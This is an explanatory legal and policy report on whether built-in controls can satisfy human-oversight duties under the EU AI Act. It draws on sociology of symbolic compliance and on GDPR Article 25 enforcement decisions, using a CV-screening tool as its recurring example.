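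The European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026. They do not cover compliance with Article 14, but they do address what human involvement can change.

Under the draft, intended purpose decides whether the uses listed in Annex III are high-risk, so a person's involvement does not take a system out of that category. The European Commission instead describes human oversight as "a prerequisite for compliance" with the rules for high-risk systems.

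Human involvement can play a limited role in qualifying a system for the exemption in Article 6(3), which covers listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm. The provider must show that at least one of four conditions applies and that the system does not profile people. The type and degree of human involvement may help to show that a tool performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or only improves work that a person has already completed. Adding a requirement for human involvement is not enough by itself. Nor can a provider qualify by dividing a product into modules, because under the draft, modules are assessed together if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. A CV-screening tool that evaluates applicants probably profiles them, which would rule out the exemption however many human approvals the employer required.

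Laux and Ruschemeier identify a weakness in the exemption. One condition covers systems that are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Automation bias can give such a system more influence than its provider intended. Yet the provider decides for itself whether the condition applies, and Article 14's rule on automation bias does not apply to exempt systems. A provider could therefore avoid the oversight duty by describing its product as mere support for human judgment. The draft guidelines require providers to demonstrate that a condition applies, but authorities supervise this self-assessment without approving it in advance.

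During the consultation, which ran until 23 July 2026, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page described the guidelines as a draft that it had yet to adopt formally, and there is no sign that it has adopted them since. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, but according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* there is no formal timetable. Adoption would not settle whether built-in controls can satisfy Article 14, a question the Commission has left to separate guidelines.

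### Are the deployer's duties too thin?

If the duty stays with organisations, it matters how much the Act requires of them. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that it requires very little. On the paper's reading, the general duty to follow the instructions for use does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight mechanisms, and the duty to monitor the system involves only passive observation, plus suspension when a risk appears. That leaves the duty to appoint competent people, which the paper considers a light requirement for the organisations closest to the system's real-world use.

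The paper's other criticism is that Article 14(4) assumes overseers can understand an AI agent's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse its actions, which they may not be able to do. Some agents work faster than people can follow, and several may interact. An automatic kill switch, which shuts a system down when a specified event occurs, works only if somebody foresaw that event. A rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, and an irreversible action may leave none. If both of the paper's criticisms are right, placing the duty on people and organisations leaves it with deployers that are required to do little and overseers who have little control over the agents.

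The text of Article 26 is a good reason to think that technical design cannot replace deployers' oversight duties. Under paragraph 2, deployers "shall assign" oversight, which is mandatory language. The overseers must have the competence, authority and support "necessary" for the job, so a nominal appointment would not meet the requirement. Paragraph 3 lets deployers choose how to implement the provider's measures, and it would be odd if they could also choose not to implement them. The duty in paragraph 1 to follow the instructions for use supports the same reading.

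The monitoring duty in paragraph 5 also requires the deployer to recognise when following the instructions may create a risk, to inform others and to suspend use. An employer can hardly do this without someone who understands the tool and has the power to stop it.

The objection still has some force because Article 26 does not set a maximum caseload, a staffing level or a standard for how many errors overseers should catch. Much also depends on how specific the provider's instructions are. Requiring two trained recruiters to review a sample of rejections every week gives the employer a far more definite task than saying only that a trained person should review the output. But detailed instructions place a heavier burden on customers, so a provider that wants its product to be easy to sell has a reason to keep them vague.

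Article 26 provides no comparable answer to the criticism about agents. Even an excellent overseer would not help an employer if the agent takes irreversible steps before anyone can understand them. Better staffing would not fix the lack of information either. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that system providers often build on another company's general-purpose model, and that the Act does not require that company to disclose enough about the model for close oversight.

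This does not support the claim that design alone is enough, because the paper's doubts apply to the technical controls as much as to the people. If an employer found that nobody could follow what its agent was doing, it would arguably have reason to suspect a risk, and therefore to suspend use under Article 26(5).

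## The view that such claims tend to become symbolic compliance

Stricter duties on deployers would change little if nobody examined how deployers carried them out. Some sociologists of law think this lack of scrutiny is common. They argue that firms respond to a vague duty by creating visible structures, which managers, lawyers and eventually judges come to treat as compliance. If they are right, many oversight-by-design products will provide little real oversight, and authorities may accept them anyway.

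### How a structure comes to stand for compliance

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman developed this theory by studying employment law. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating by race or sex, among other grounds, but does not define discrimination or specify how courts should recognise it. In *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990), Edelman traced changes in the personnel practices of 52 organisations. The civil rights laws of the 1960s had created a climate in which arbitrary treatment of employees threatened an employer's legitimacy. Employers responded by expanding due process at work, although the statutes did not explicitly require any particular structure.

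Personnel managers and company lawyers decided what the law would mean in practice. In retelling the theory, *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) describes them as more concerned with protecting the employer from lawsuits than with ending discrimination. They wrote policies, set up grievance procedures and appointed diversity officers, and these practices spread as professionals shared them with colleagues elsewhere. A written policy may be the first step towards changing a workplace, but a company can also appoint a diversity officer with no power or run a complaints board that rejects every complaint.

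Disputes then move inside the company. An employee who suspects discrimination takes the complaint to the diversity officer, who may pass it to an internal review team. The people who interpret the law at each stage work for the company, and some of them designed the procedure. Edelman calls this "managerialization". Handling complaints this way discourages some employees from suing, and when others sue, the argument is often about the company's procedures rather than what happened to the employee.

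In the last stage of this process, judges move from mentioning that an employer has a grievance procedure to treating it as relevant evidence, and eventually some infer from its existence that the employer did not discriminate. Edelman calls the whole process legal endogeneity because the law takes part of its meaning from the organisations it regulates.

The Supreme Court gave employers another reason to build such structures. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), it held that merely having a grievance procedure did not protect an employer from liability for sexual harassment, but suggested that a better procedure might. In *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* (1998), it gave employers a defence if they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the opportunities provided. Although the test required reasonable care, it gave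 employers a strong incentive to have a procedure they could show to a court.

### What judges did with the structures

*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the last step on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' structures. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same sample to examine who won.

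The researchers took every fiftieth opinion from a legal database, separately for district courts, where cases begin, and for circuit courts, which hear appeals. Law students with at least 100 hours of training recorded how judges treated 45 types of structure, such as antidiscrimination policies, employee handbooks and plans for redundancies. They counted a judge as deferring if the judge used a structure as evidence of nondiscrimination in any of three ways:

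- The judge never asked whether the structure was adequate. In *Grubb v. W. A. Foote Memorial Hospital* (1984), the appeal court counted it against an employee that he had not used the grievance procedure, although the personnel director had told him it would be "useless".
- The judge called the structure adequate while describing facts that plainly showed otherwise. In *Lacy v. Ameritech* (1988), the court dismissed evidence that the employer had changed its rating system and had rated similar white employees more favourably.
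- The judge admitted that the structure was deficient but relied on it anyway. In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), a harassment policy required the employee to report first to her supervisor, who was the alleged harasser. The court still ruled for the employer.

The researchers did not count an opinion as deferential if it showed even brief scrutiny, whether or not the judge reached the right answer. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), the employer said its rule against employing relatives had prevented a woman's promotion. The court looked at how the rule was applied, found that the employer had often ignored it for men whose wives worked there, and ruled for the woman.

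District judges deferred to at least one structure in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in more than 35% by 1999. In the circuit courts the rate rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s. Across the sample, judges deferred to an average of 0.40 structures per opinion, examined and approved 0.22, and examined and rejected 0.20. They therefore rejected nearly half of the structures they examined. The unexamined structures may have been better, since judges may look more closely when an employee brings strong evidence against a structure.

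In Krieger and colleagues' main model, each employer structure a judge deferred to was associated with a reduction of about two-thirds in the odds that the employee would win anything, so an even chance would fall to about one in four. The reduction was only slightly larger when the judge had examined the structure and found it adequate, so an unexamined structure helped an employer in court almost as much.

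It is unclear from the opinions whether deference caused these results, because a judge who had already decided for the employer might have cited its policies to justify the ruling. Krieger and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that such justification explains the whole association. The association was strongest for liberal judges, who otherwise favoured employees more. It also held when employers asked the court to decide claims of intentional discrimination without a trial, although judges may not draw inferences against the employee at that stage. But neither finding rules out the simpler explanation that employees with weak cases also had little evidence to challenge the employer's structures.

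Edelman and colleagues found that judges deferred most when the employee had little power and when the law required a ruling on something nobody could observe, such as an employer's motives. Human oversight under the AI Act seems to fit both conditions. Rejected job applicants have little power, and whether a recruiter was aware of automation bias is as hard to observe as a motive. But the study covered American judges, who mostly relied on what the two sides presented. A European market surveillance authority can investigate for itself, and could examine a product before anyone has sued.

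### Vague duties in privacy law

Waldman argues that compliance with privacy law is also becoming symbolic. He interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives of firms that sell compliance products, watched product demonstrations, and followed the industry's conferences, webinars and journals. He concludes that training courses, audits and paper trails are often accepted as compliance with the law but give consumers little protection.

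He supports his complaint that Article 25 of the GDPR is too vague by noting that scholars have variously taken data protection by design to mean general principles, specific technologies, a set of values, or something like the law on defective products. He finds official guidance little better, and quotes European regulators' advice that companies which put privacy "at the forefront of product development" would be well placed to respect privacy by design. This is nearly circular, but the advice dates from 2014, before the EU adopted the GDPR, so it is weak evidence of how regulators explain Article 25 now. Lee Bygrave was also sceptical in *Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2017), arguing that flaws in Article 25, including weak incentives, would probably limit its influence on how developers build systems.

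Waldman argues that the risk of symbolic compliance is greatest when a law combines a vague standard with procedural duties that firms can easily document. In his account, vagueness alone does not produce symbolic compliance. He cites the GDPR, which requires firms to keep records of processing and to complete impact assessments before using data in risky ways. A firm that is unsure whether its design protects people can still complete the assessment. He also found that professional literature often presents such assessments mainly as a way to reduce the company's exposure to penalties.

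The AI Act also combines a vague standard, "effective" oversight, with duties to keep logs and documentation, where compliance is easier to demonstrate. But Article 14 is more specific than Title VII or Article 25 of the GDPR, because it lists the abilities that overseers must have. That makes it harder for a seller to present an approval gate and a log as sufficient.

The legal scholar Margot Kaminski has replied to such criticism that the GDPR's vague terms become clear when read with regulators' guidance, as its drafters intended. Waldman answers that companies interpret the law first and build systems around their interpretation, which they may have entrenched by the time a court rules. Something similar could happen with human oversight, since sellers can teach customers before December 2027 that oversight means an approval button.

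Outside vendors add to this risk. On ProMarket's *Privacy law* page, the summary of an article by Waldman describes a new industry of technology vendors that code their own interpretations of privacy law. An oversight-by-design product likewise codes its developers' interpretation of Article 14. They decide which proposals a recruiter must approve, what the recruiter sees, and what the log records. If many employers buy the same product, that interpretation may become normal practice before any authority has considered it.

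Waldman's evidence shows how professionals talk about compliance and what vendors sell them. It does not measure how common hollow compliance is, or whether firms that buy these products protect privacy worse than other firms do. He acknowledges that many privacy professionals work hard for consumers, and he thinks the process in privacy law is incomplete and can still be reversed.

Kimberly Krawiec, another legal scholar, had argued more broadly in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that internal compliance programmes may be largely window dressing that gains a firm legitimacy in the market and lenient treatment under the law. In fields ranging from environmental to securities law, US law reduces or removes a company's liability if the company can demonstrate an effective programme. Krawiec found little evidence that these programmes reduce misconduct.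 The results could be too little deterrence and a great deal of money spent on programmes that don't work.

Her argument helps explain why an employer might knowingly buy an approval gate that never corrects a decision. The gate is still worth paying for if the employer expects it to reduce its legal risk. Sellers would then compete to offer the product that looks most convincing to a regulator while taking up the least of recruiters' time.

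### The "human in the loop" as a symbol

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) are similarly suspicious of the phrase "human in the loop". They define humanwashing by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. Promoters of a humanwashed system use the presence of a person somewhere in its process to present it in the best possible light, without disclosing its possible drawbacks.

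Wilson and colleagues begin by arguing that promoters of AI decision systems blur two meanings of "in the loop". The word "loop" comes from engineering. In a remotely controlled robot, sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the motors. A human supervisor who joins this loop can change what the robot does. In everyday speech, being kept "in the loop" means only that somebody keeps you informed, usually without expecting you to act. A recruiter who receives a daily summary of rejections is in the loop in the everyday sense, but a buyer who hears the phrase may think the recruiter controls each decision.

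Some GDPR protections apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a firm has a reason to mention a human without saying what that person does. Wilson and colleagues also quote the scholar Ben Green, who argues that policies requiring human oversight can "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms" in government. On this view, an ineffective safeguard may be worse than none, because an employer might not have risked using the tool without it.

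The paper advises readers to ask what effect the human has on decisions and whether anyone has produced evidence of it. If the human has no evident effect, the paper considers the claim likely to be humanwashing. The suspicion is sensible, but the test is rough because it can't distinguish a recruiter who reads an accurate tool's proposals and approves them all from one who approves them without reading. The paper states a position and contains no data of its own, so its claim that the phrase is inappropriate for today's dominant decision systems remains an assertion.

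Hollow oversight can also harm the overseer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish described how people blame a human operator for the failure of an automated system that the operator had little control over. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who were used to automated flight, suddenly had to fly by hand. Public accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' mistakes.

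Suppose the CV-screening tool has an approval gate and rejects qualified applicants with foreign degrees. The recruiter has 30 seconds for each file and no information about how the tool assesses qualifications, but the log will still record the recruiter's name beside every rejection. The recruiter would not be the one in breach of the AI Act, but the employer could discipline the recruiter, and the provider could cite the approvals as proof that a human made the decisions. The approval gate would then mainly shift blame to the recruiter, although the seller presents it as a safeguard.

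### When open-ended duties strengthen practice

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan reached a more hopeful conclusion about vague duties. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), they interviewed chief privacy officers whose peers regarded them as leaders. Waldman reports that these officers treated legal rules as a minimum. Several described themselves as stewards of people's data, and some saw their main task as keeping the trust of customers and employees.

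Bamberger and Mulligan attributed this attitude to several pressures acting together. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had broad power over "unfair or deceptive" practices and was using it against companies that mishandled data. Officers could not be sure what the agency would object to next, so they had reason to look beyond existing rules. State laws required companies to notify people of data breaches, which made failures public. Advocates and journalists drew attention to bad practice, and a growing profession helped officers learn from one another. Their later book, *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), which also covered four European countries, summed up the regulatory pressures as ambiguity combined with accountability.

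The interviews are limited because leading officers describing their own work are unlikely to represent the average firm. Officers' good intentions may also fail to reach the product. In earlier interviews, Waldman found that some engineers made privacy decisions case by case and put speed and efficiency first, even where the company's privacy office took a broader view. A provider's compliance chief could likewise care a great deal about recruiters' understanding while the product team competes on how many applications a recruiter can clear in an hour.

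In both accounts, legislators leave the meaning of a duty open, and professionals inside companies decide it. But Edelman's compliance officers often lack authority and face courts that stop asking questions once they see a procedure. Bamberger and Mulligan's privacy officers have influence within their firms and expect an outside agency to keep asking questions.

One sign of whether human oversight has become symbolic would be how much power the people in charge of it have. Some of them will delay a launch or suspend a tool over managers' objections if Bamberger and Mulligan's account fits, but they will mostly produce documents if Edelman's does. Another sign would be how firms react when an authority penalises another firm. They might reduce recruiters' caseloads and change what the screen shows, or they might add another confirmation box.

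It would also matter whether anyone held firms to results. Krieger and colleagues cite research on American employers which found that plans with concrete goals increased the number of women and minority managers when employers were accountable for meeting them. Diversity training and diversity evaluations had little effect. This suggests that internal structures need not be merely symbolic, and that they work better when someone outside the firm checks their results.

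How authorities enforce the AI Act may therefore decide which account fits it. Nobody can observe this yet, but privacy fines, and failed audits and certificates in other industries, give some indication of how often regulators check whether a compliance structure works in practice.

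## What privacy regulators accepted and rejected

Article 25 of the GDPR, on data protection by design, has produced the closest European record of regulators judging protections that firms build into their systems. Its first paragraph requires controllers to use technical and organisational measures to implement data protection principles "in an effective manner". Article 14 of the AI Act similarly requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system. The second paragraph of Article 25 adds data protection by default. Under its standard settings, a system must process only the data needed for each purpose, and must not make personal data accessible to an unlimited audience unless the person concerned intervenes.

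In *Unlocking Data Protection By Design & By Default*, a report for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, Michelakaki and Barros Vale (2023) reviewed how authorities and courts in the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom had applied Article 25 up to March 2023. From more than 150 decisions that mentioned the article, they selected 92 cases, of which 82 were decisions by data protection authorities and 10 were court rulings. They chose the cases they considered most important for their context, reasoning or consequences, so the sample can show how authorities reason but not how often they accept a design.

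Their country table lists 81 decisions, with fines of about €772 million in total:

| Country | Decisions | Total fines (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 17 | 67.6 |
| Finland | 12 | 0.7 |
| Poland | 12 | 2.5 |
| Belgium | 6 | 0.3 |
| Greece | 5 | 9.7 |
| Iceland | 5 | 0.03 |
| Hungary | 4 | 0.8 |
| Ireland | 4 | 670.0 |
| Romania | 4 | 0.2 |
| Seven others | 12 | 20.0 |

Two Irish decisions against Meta account for the whole Irish figure and 87% of the overall sum. The amounts are totals for whole decisions, which often cover other breaches too. For example, only €75 million of the €405 million Instagram fine was for breaching Article 25.

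Michelakaki and Barros Vale conclude that Article 25 is "capable of real bite" and is not too vague to enforce. On this evidence, Waldman overstates the article's vagueness when he calls it meaningless. But they did not examine whether firms improved their products afterwards, so his wider worry about symbolic compliance remains unresolved.

### Effectiveness as the test

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, explains the test in its guidelines on Article 25, finalised in October 2020. Michelakaki and Barros Vale report that the guidelines place effectiveness "at the heart" of data protection by design. The law therefore prescribes no particular measure, because the right one depends on the context, but controllers must demonstrate that their measures have an actual effect. They can do this with quantitative or qualitative indicators, or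 by explaining the reasoning behind the measures.

If authorities applied the same test to CV screening, an employer would have to do more than show that its approval gate worked. It could measure how often recruiters catch applicants the tool wrongly rejected. The EDPB's approach also seems to allow the employer to explain why it expects the gate to catch them, though that would be much weaker evidence.

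Under the guidelines, privacy-enhancing technologies, such as tools that encrypt data or add statistical noise to hide individuals, can likewise help a controller comply with Article 25, but they do not necessarily satisfy it on their own.

Rules and training count as measures too. The Hungarian authority fined an employer about €2,860 after someone used an employee's desk, computer and email account while he was off sick. The employer had no rules on how staff could use such accounts or what should happen to them when someone was away. In Greece, the education ministry used Webex for remote lessons during the pandemic. The Greek authority acknowledged that the ministry had taken specific measures, but still found a breach of Article 25(1). Among other criticisms, it said the checks on users' identities were insufficient as a security measure because the people doing them had no proper training.

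Training alone does not satisfy authorities either. A probation officer at a Polish district court lost an unencrypted USB stick with data on 400 people. The court had trained its staff and told them which technical protections to apply. The Polish authority, UODO, replied that employees cannot take over the controller's duties and that the court should not have used unsecured sticks at all. The decision gives some support to sellers of oversight by design, because UODO preferred a protection that did not depend on each employee's diligence.

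A measure also has to keep working. In a case against Virgin Mobile Polska, UODO described security as "an ongoing process, not just a one-time action". The Finnish publisher Otavamedia had a channel for people to request their data, but a technical error left some requests unanswered for seven months. The Finnish authority fined it €85,000 and said that setting up a channel is not enough if the controller does not check that it works. The same reasoning would apply to a stop button that nobody has tested since installation.

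UODO fined Warsaw University of Technology about €9,900 and gave it little credit for keeping logs. An intruder had used a lecturer's credentials to reach a database and download personal data about students, applicants and lecturers. The university ran antivirus software, installed updates and monitored activity through logs. UODO considered this insufficient because the university had neither formally assessed the risks nor tested the application for weaknesses.

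Authorities often name the missing measure. UODO told the university that it should have added a random element when encoding passwords. The Italian authority, the Garante, faulted Bologna airport for leaving whistleblowers' reports unencrypted and rejected its argument that encryption cost too much. But Michelakaki and Barros Vale find that most authorities are reluctant to say which measures would have been appropriate. A firm may therefore learn what another company lacked but not find a design it can safely copy.

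### Built-in measures that failed

The Facebook scraping case is the largest in the review in which an authority rejected safeguards already in operation. Facebook's search and contact-import tools let people enter a phone number or email address and find the matching profile. Scrapers, who collect data automatically in bulk, could enter random numbers and learn whom they belonged to. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2022) opened an inquiry in April 2021 after the media reported that a dataset covering about 533 million Facebook users was available online.

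Meta had limited how many lookups a user could make in a given time, and had a dedicated team to prevent and detect scraping. It argued that these measures were industry best practice. According to Michelakaki and Barros Vale, the Irish authority found them inadequate for processing on this scale, given how likely random numbers were to match real users. The authority suggested that the tools could have returned several near matches instead of one exact profile, and that Meta could have detected automated lookups.

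Of the €265 million fine, €150 million was for breaching Article 25(1) and the rest was for default settings under Article 25(2). Facebook made phone numbers and email addresses searchable unless users changed the setting. This applied even to numbers supplied only for two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, so people who gave a number to protect their accounts also became searchable by that number by default.

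The EDPB's *Irish Supervisory Authority announces decision in Facebook “Data Scraping” inquiry* records that Meta also received a reprimand and an order to take specified remedial steps by a deadline. Meta was fined even though, according to a company spokesman quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta slapped with fine of €265 million for data breaches*, it had removed the ability to scrape with phone numbers during the period under investigation.

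Meta could cite a technical control and people assigned to the task, roughly as an employer could cite an approval gate and a named recruiter. The Irish authority still asked whether the two together had dealt with a foreseeable risk. But the failure was unusually easy to prove, because the data had appeared on the internet. A recruiter who overlooks the tool's mistakes leaves no such evidence, so an authority would find it harder to prove that the oversight had failed.

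The Instagram case concerned children who switched to business accounts, which Instagram allowed at any age. Until 2019, it required users who switched to publish contact details. The accounts were also public by default. Meta had restricted direct messages to minors and taken other steps against grooming and exploitation. The Irish authority objected that these steps dealt with problems after they arose instead of preventing them. Meta had not limited who could see the children's contact details or made it clear to the children that the details would be public.

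In that decision, the Irish authority accepted that Article 25 gives controllers some choice of measures. It also stated that a risk is a possibility of harm, so the authority does not have to prove that a child was harmed. If an authority applied the same reasoning to human oversight, it could act against a design that was likely to let errors through without first finding an applicant whom the employer had wrongly rejected.

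A smaller Polish case is closer to an oversight problem. A waste management company held a list of addresses where people were in quarantine, and the list reached unauthorised recipients. The company had foreseen that employees or associates might steal or remove data, and it had procedures, confidentiality agreements, training, anti-theft alarms and encryption. UODO found these measures too general because they did not address what an employee with legitimate access might do, such as leave a printed list on a desk or photograph it and share the picture. UODO reprimanded the company, finding that it should have considered "the human factor" as a source of risk and tested its measures regularly.

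Each of the company's measures was sensible, but together they failed because they did not cover how an authorised person could defeat them. The equivalent for the CV-screening tool is a recruiter who is authorised to approve rejections and approves them all without reading them. Password controls and tamper-proof logs would not stop that, and a provider that had foreseen only unauthorised approvals would have made much the same mistake.

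In early 2021 the Garante restricted TikTok's processing of data about users under 13. TikTok asked users to state their age and monitored their behaviour for signs that they were younger, but the Garante considered both measures unsuitable for keeping children out. It ordered TikTok to introduce suitable barriers and to temporarily limit its processing of data about users whose age it could not verify. It left TikTok to find a solution without saying which method of age verification it would accept.

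In two other cases, controls existed but did not do what people might expect. When users of the chat service Discord clicked the "X" on its main window, it stayed connected to the voice channel and others could still hear them. Discord answered that this was intentional, similar applications worked the same way, and users could change the setting. The French authority, CNIL, found that users could not reasonably expect this without a clear notice, and fined the company €800,000 under Article 25(2). The Spanish supermarket chain Mercadona used facial recognition to keep out people convicted of crimes connected to its shops. The Spanish authority found that Mercadona had no legal basis for this, that giving guards photographs would have been less intrusive, and that a simple mask could defeat the system.

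In the Discord decision, CNIL judged a button by what an ordinary user would understand it to do. An authority could examine an override, such as a stop button, in the same way. A "stop" button that only closes the recruiter's screen while the tool continues to send rejections would give a false sense of control.

One case involved AI directly. Budapest Bank used software that was supposed to detect emotions in recorded helpline calls, and prioritized calling back the customers who sounded most upset. The Hungarian authority fined the bank about €700,000 in 2022 for several breaches, including breaches of both paragraphs of Article 25. The bank had not told callers about the analysis and had not properly balanced its interests against their rights. The authority stressed that explanations must be comprehensible when the technology is complex. It was concerned with what customers knew, but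 the same point would apply at least as strongly to employees who have to question a system's output.

### Designs that authorities accepted

Acceptances are much rarer in the review. The clearest is Danish. During the pandemic, the IT University of Copenhagen used a program called ProctorExam to watch for cheating in remote exams. It recorded students' video, sound and screens. In January 2021 the Danish authority, Datatilsynet, found that this complied with the GDPR, including Article 25, for several reasons:

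- The university had searched the market and chosen the least intrusive product.
- The program recorded only while the exam was in progress and was easy to install and remove.
- It asked for no more access to students' computers than it needed, and the university had configured it not to collect irrelevant information such as search history.
- It encrypted the recordings during transfer and storage.
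- The university kept them for only 21 days and limited which employees could see them.

Datatilsynet still recommended two-factor authentication for staff, so a design could pass without being the best possible one.

Later that year, the Garante reached the opposite result in a case about Bocconi University in Milan, which used a program called Respondus for the same purpose. Respondus captured unnecessary details, such as which applications were running on a student's computer. The university kept the data for five years, and for twelve months after the end of any legal dispute. Respondus only flagged suspicious behaviour, and a supervisor then decided whether to invalidate the exam. The supervisor's review did not remedy these faults, and the Garante fined the university €200,000. A regulator can therefore treat similar products differently depending on what the buyer selects and how it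 configures the software.

Courts also gave weight to encryption in disputes over cloud storage, provided the cloud company did not hold the keys. In a French case, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, could not access the keys to encrypted health data. In 2021, a Belgian administrative court accepted that encryption with separate key management could be an effective additional safeguard for a Flemish public body that used a US-owned provider. By contrast, the Greek telecoms company Cosmote replaced customers' identities with codes but held the means to reverse them. Cosmote wanted the data only for statistics, so the Greek authority decided that the company should have anonymised it. Of Cosmote's €6 million fine, €1.3 million was for breaching Article 25(1).

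A system can lack a feature without breaching data protection law. An Austrian shopper asked a loyalty programme to delete only part of his data, including when and where he had shopped. The company offered to delete everything or nothing. The Austrian authority accepted this because the company could not have run the programme if it had to grant such requests.

An inspector can check most of the properties that persuaded Datatilsynet by examining the software and its settings, including how long the system stores recordings, whether it encrypts them and who can open them. Datatilsynet's reasons did not depend on whether staff judged suspected cheats well. For the AI Act, the decision is good evidence that an authority might accept a claim that an override works or that a gate holds every rejection. It is much weaker support for a claim that a recruiter understands the tool's limits or resists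 automation bias, since no setting can guarantee either.

The decision also shows that a buyer can help its case by documenting its choice. An employer would be in a better position if it had compared several CV-screening tools, rather than relying on a brochure, and could explain why it chose the one that shows recruiters the reasons for a low score.

### Who answers for a bought-in safeguard

Article 25 of the GDPR binds only controllers. Recital 78 encourages producers of software and services to consider data protection in their designs but does not oblige them to. Controllers must also choose processors that offer sufficient guarantees. As a result, when a supplier's product proves inadequate, the customer is usually responsible under Article 25.

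Poland's data protection regulator, UODO, faulted two companies for not checking their processors' security practices. The energy company Fortum relied on a processor called PIKA to introduce a new system. PIKA did not secure it properly, and outsiders copied data on 137,314 customers. UODO found that Fortum had not supervised PIKA's work at any stage or checked whether it followed accepted security standards. This failure to audit and inspect the processor breached Article 25(1). The loan company ID Finance lost data on 140,699 clients through a weakness at its processor. UODO fined it about €250,000 because it had not regularly checked how the processor looked for vulnerabilities.

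The Belgian finance ministry took the argument about suppliers further. It published tax documents through FisconetPlus, a database that ran on Microsoft's SharePoint Online. In 2019 a man who wanted a brochure on VAT-exempt invoices complained that the ministry required him to log in with a Microsoft account. The ministry replied that Microsoft had not required an account when the ministry chose the platform. Microsoft had introduced the login later, worldwide, for security reasons, and the ministry said it had no choice but to continue for the time being.

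Michelakaki and Barros Vale describe the outcome inconsistently. In one passage, they say the ministry avoided a finding of breach because of Microsoft's unilateral change. In another, they say the authority found breaches of both Article 25(1) and Article 25(2). In the decision itself, *Décision quant au fond 82/2020* (2020), the Autorité de protection des données found that the ministry breached Article 25(1) and made no finding under Article 25(2).

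The Autorité de protection des données reasoned that the ministry had determined the means of processing by choosing Microsoft's services and signing the contracts. Whether Microsoft required a login at the time of signing was a matter between the ministry and Microsoft, and did not reduce the ministry's obligations to citizens, even if Microsoft shared responsibility for the login.

The ministry also pointed out that people could use a basic search page without an account, or open an "anonymous" Microsoft account with a random username. The authority counted the anonymous account against the ministry, because it proved that the ordinary account collected more data than necessary. Having a basic option also did not justify weaker protection in the more convenient one. Inspectors found that Microsoft placed advertising cookies even with the anonymous account, as it did with the ordinary one.

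The authority relied on findings that the ministry had apparently neither analysed the risks of using Microsoft nor limited them by contract. It concluded that the ministry should have carried out a formal impact assessment, but issued only a reprimand. Belgian law did not allow the authority to fine public bodies, and the ministry had removed the Microsoft login after an interim order.

Suppose the provider of the CV-screening tool issues an update that lets recruiters approve 50 rejections with one click. If an authority followed the Belgian reasoning, an employer that kept using the tool could not excuse itself by saying the provider had made the change. The employer would at least have to notice the change and decide whether its oversight still worked.

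In Denmark, a supplier altered the program that Kolding municipality used to manage access rights, which made documents in about 400,000 cases available to all 2,400 employees. The municipality did not notice for several years. The Danish data protection authority, Datatilsynet, based its decision on the GDPR's security rules rather than Article 25, but it too blamed the municipality for failing to monitor.

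Under the AI Act, by contrast, a market surveillance authority will also be able to act against the provider, because Article 14 binds providers directly. The data protection cases are therefore weak evidence of how strictly authorities will treat providers.

They may also overstate how strictly authorities will treat deployers. Under the GDPR, if the customer wasn't responsible for a badly designed product, nobody might have been. Under the AI Act, the provider has legal duties of its own, and an employer could argue that it was entitled to trust the provider to meet them. That argument would have some force if the defect was hidden in the software, but much less if the employer never checked how its recruiters used the tool, since Article 26 requires it to monitor the system and assign capable people to oversee it. That kind of neglect was central to the Fortum and ID Finance cases.

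### Decisions since the 2023 review

Ireland's authority has continued to impose large fines under Article 25, including €345 million on TikTok in September 2023, partly because the platform made children's accounts public by default. Italy's Garante and the Berlin authority objected to parts of the Irish draft, so the EDPB had to settle the dispute, including whether TikTok's age checks breached Article 25(1). The EDPB seriously doubted that the checks were effective, but decided that it lacked enough information about the state of the art to find a breach. The Garante had rejected TikTok's age checks two years earlier. The decisions suggest that an authority may doubt a safeguard and still be unable to find a breach without evidence of what better technology was available.

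This could help providers of oversight tools in the first years of the AI Act. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether an interface keeps people alert, so an authority may struggle to show that a provider fell short of the state of the art.

On 12 December 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission adopted two decisions against Meta over a data breach the company had reported in September 2018, according to the commission's *Inquiries into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited (Token Breach)*. The fines totalled €251 million, including €240 million for breaches of Article 25. Attackers had exploited an interaction between a video uploader and a feature for previewing one's own profile, which produced a digital token that gave full access to another person's account. The commission's deputy commissioner, Graham Doyle, blamed a failure to build in data protection "throughout the design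 and development cycle". A provider that tests an approval gate, an alert system and an override separately could also miss a danger that comes from their interaction.

In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, 2023), which followed a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that a controller's security measures were inappropriate. National courts must assess the measures against the risks. But in a claim for compensation, the controller has to prove that its measures were appropriate, and it does not escape liability merely because a third party caused the damage.

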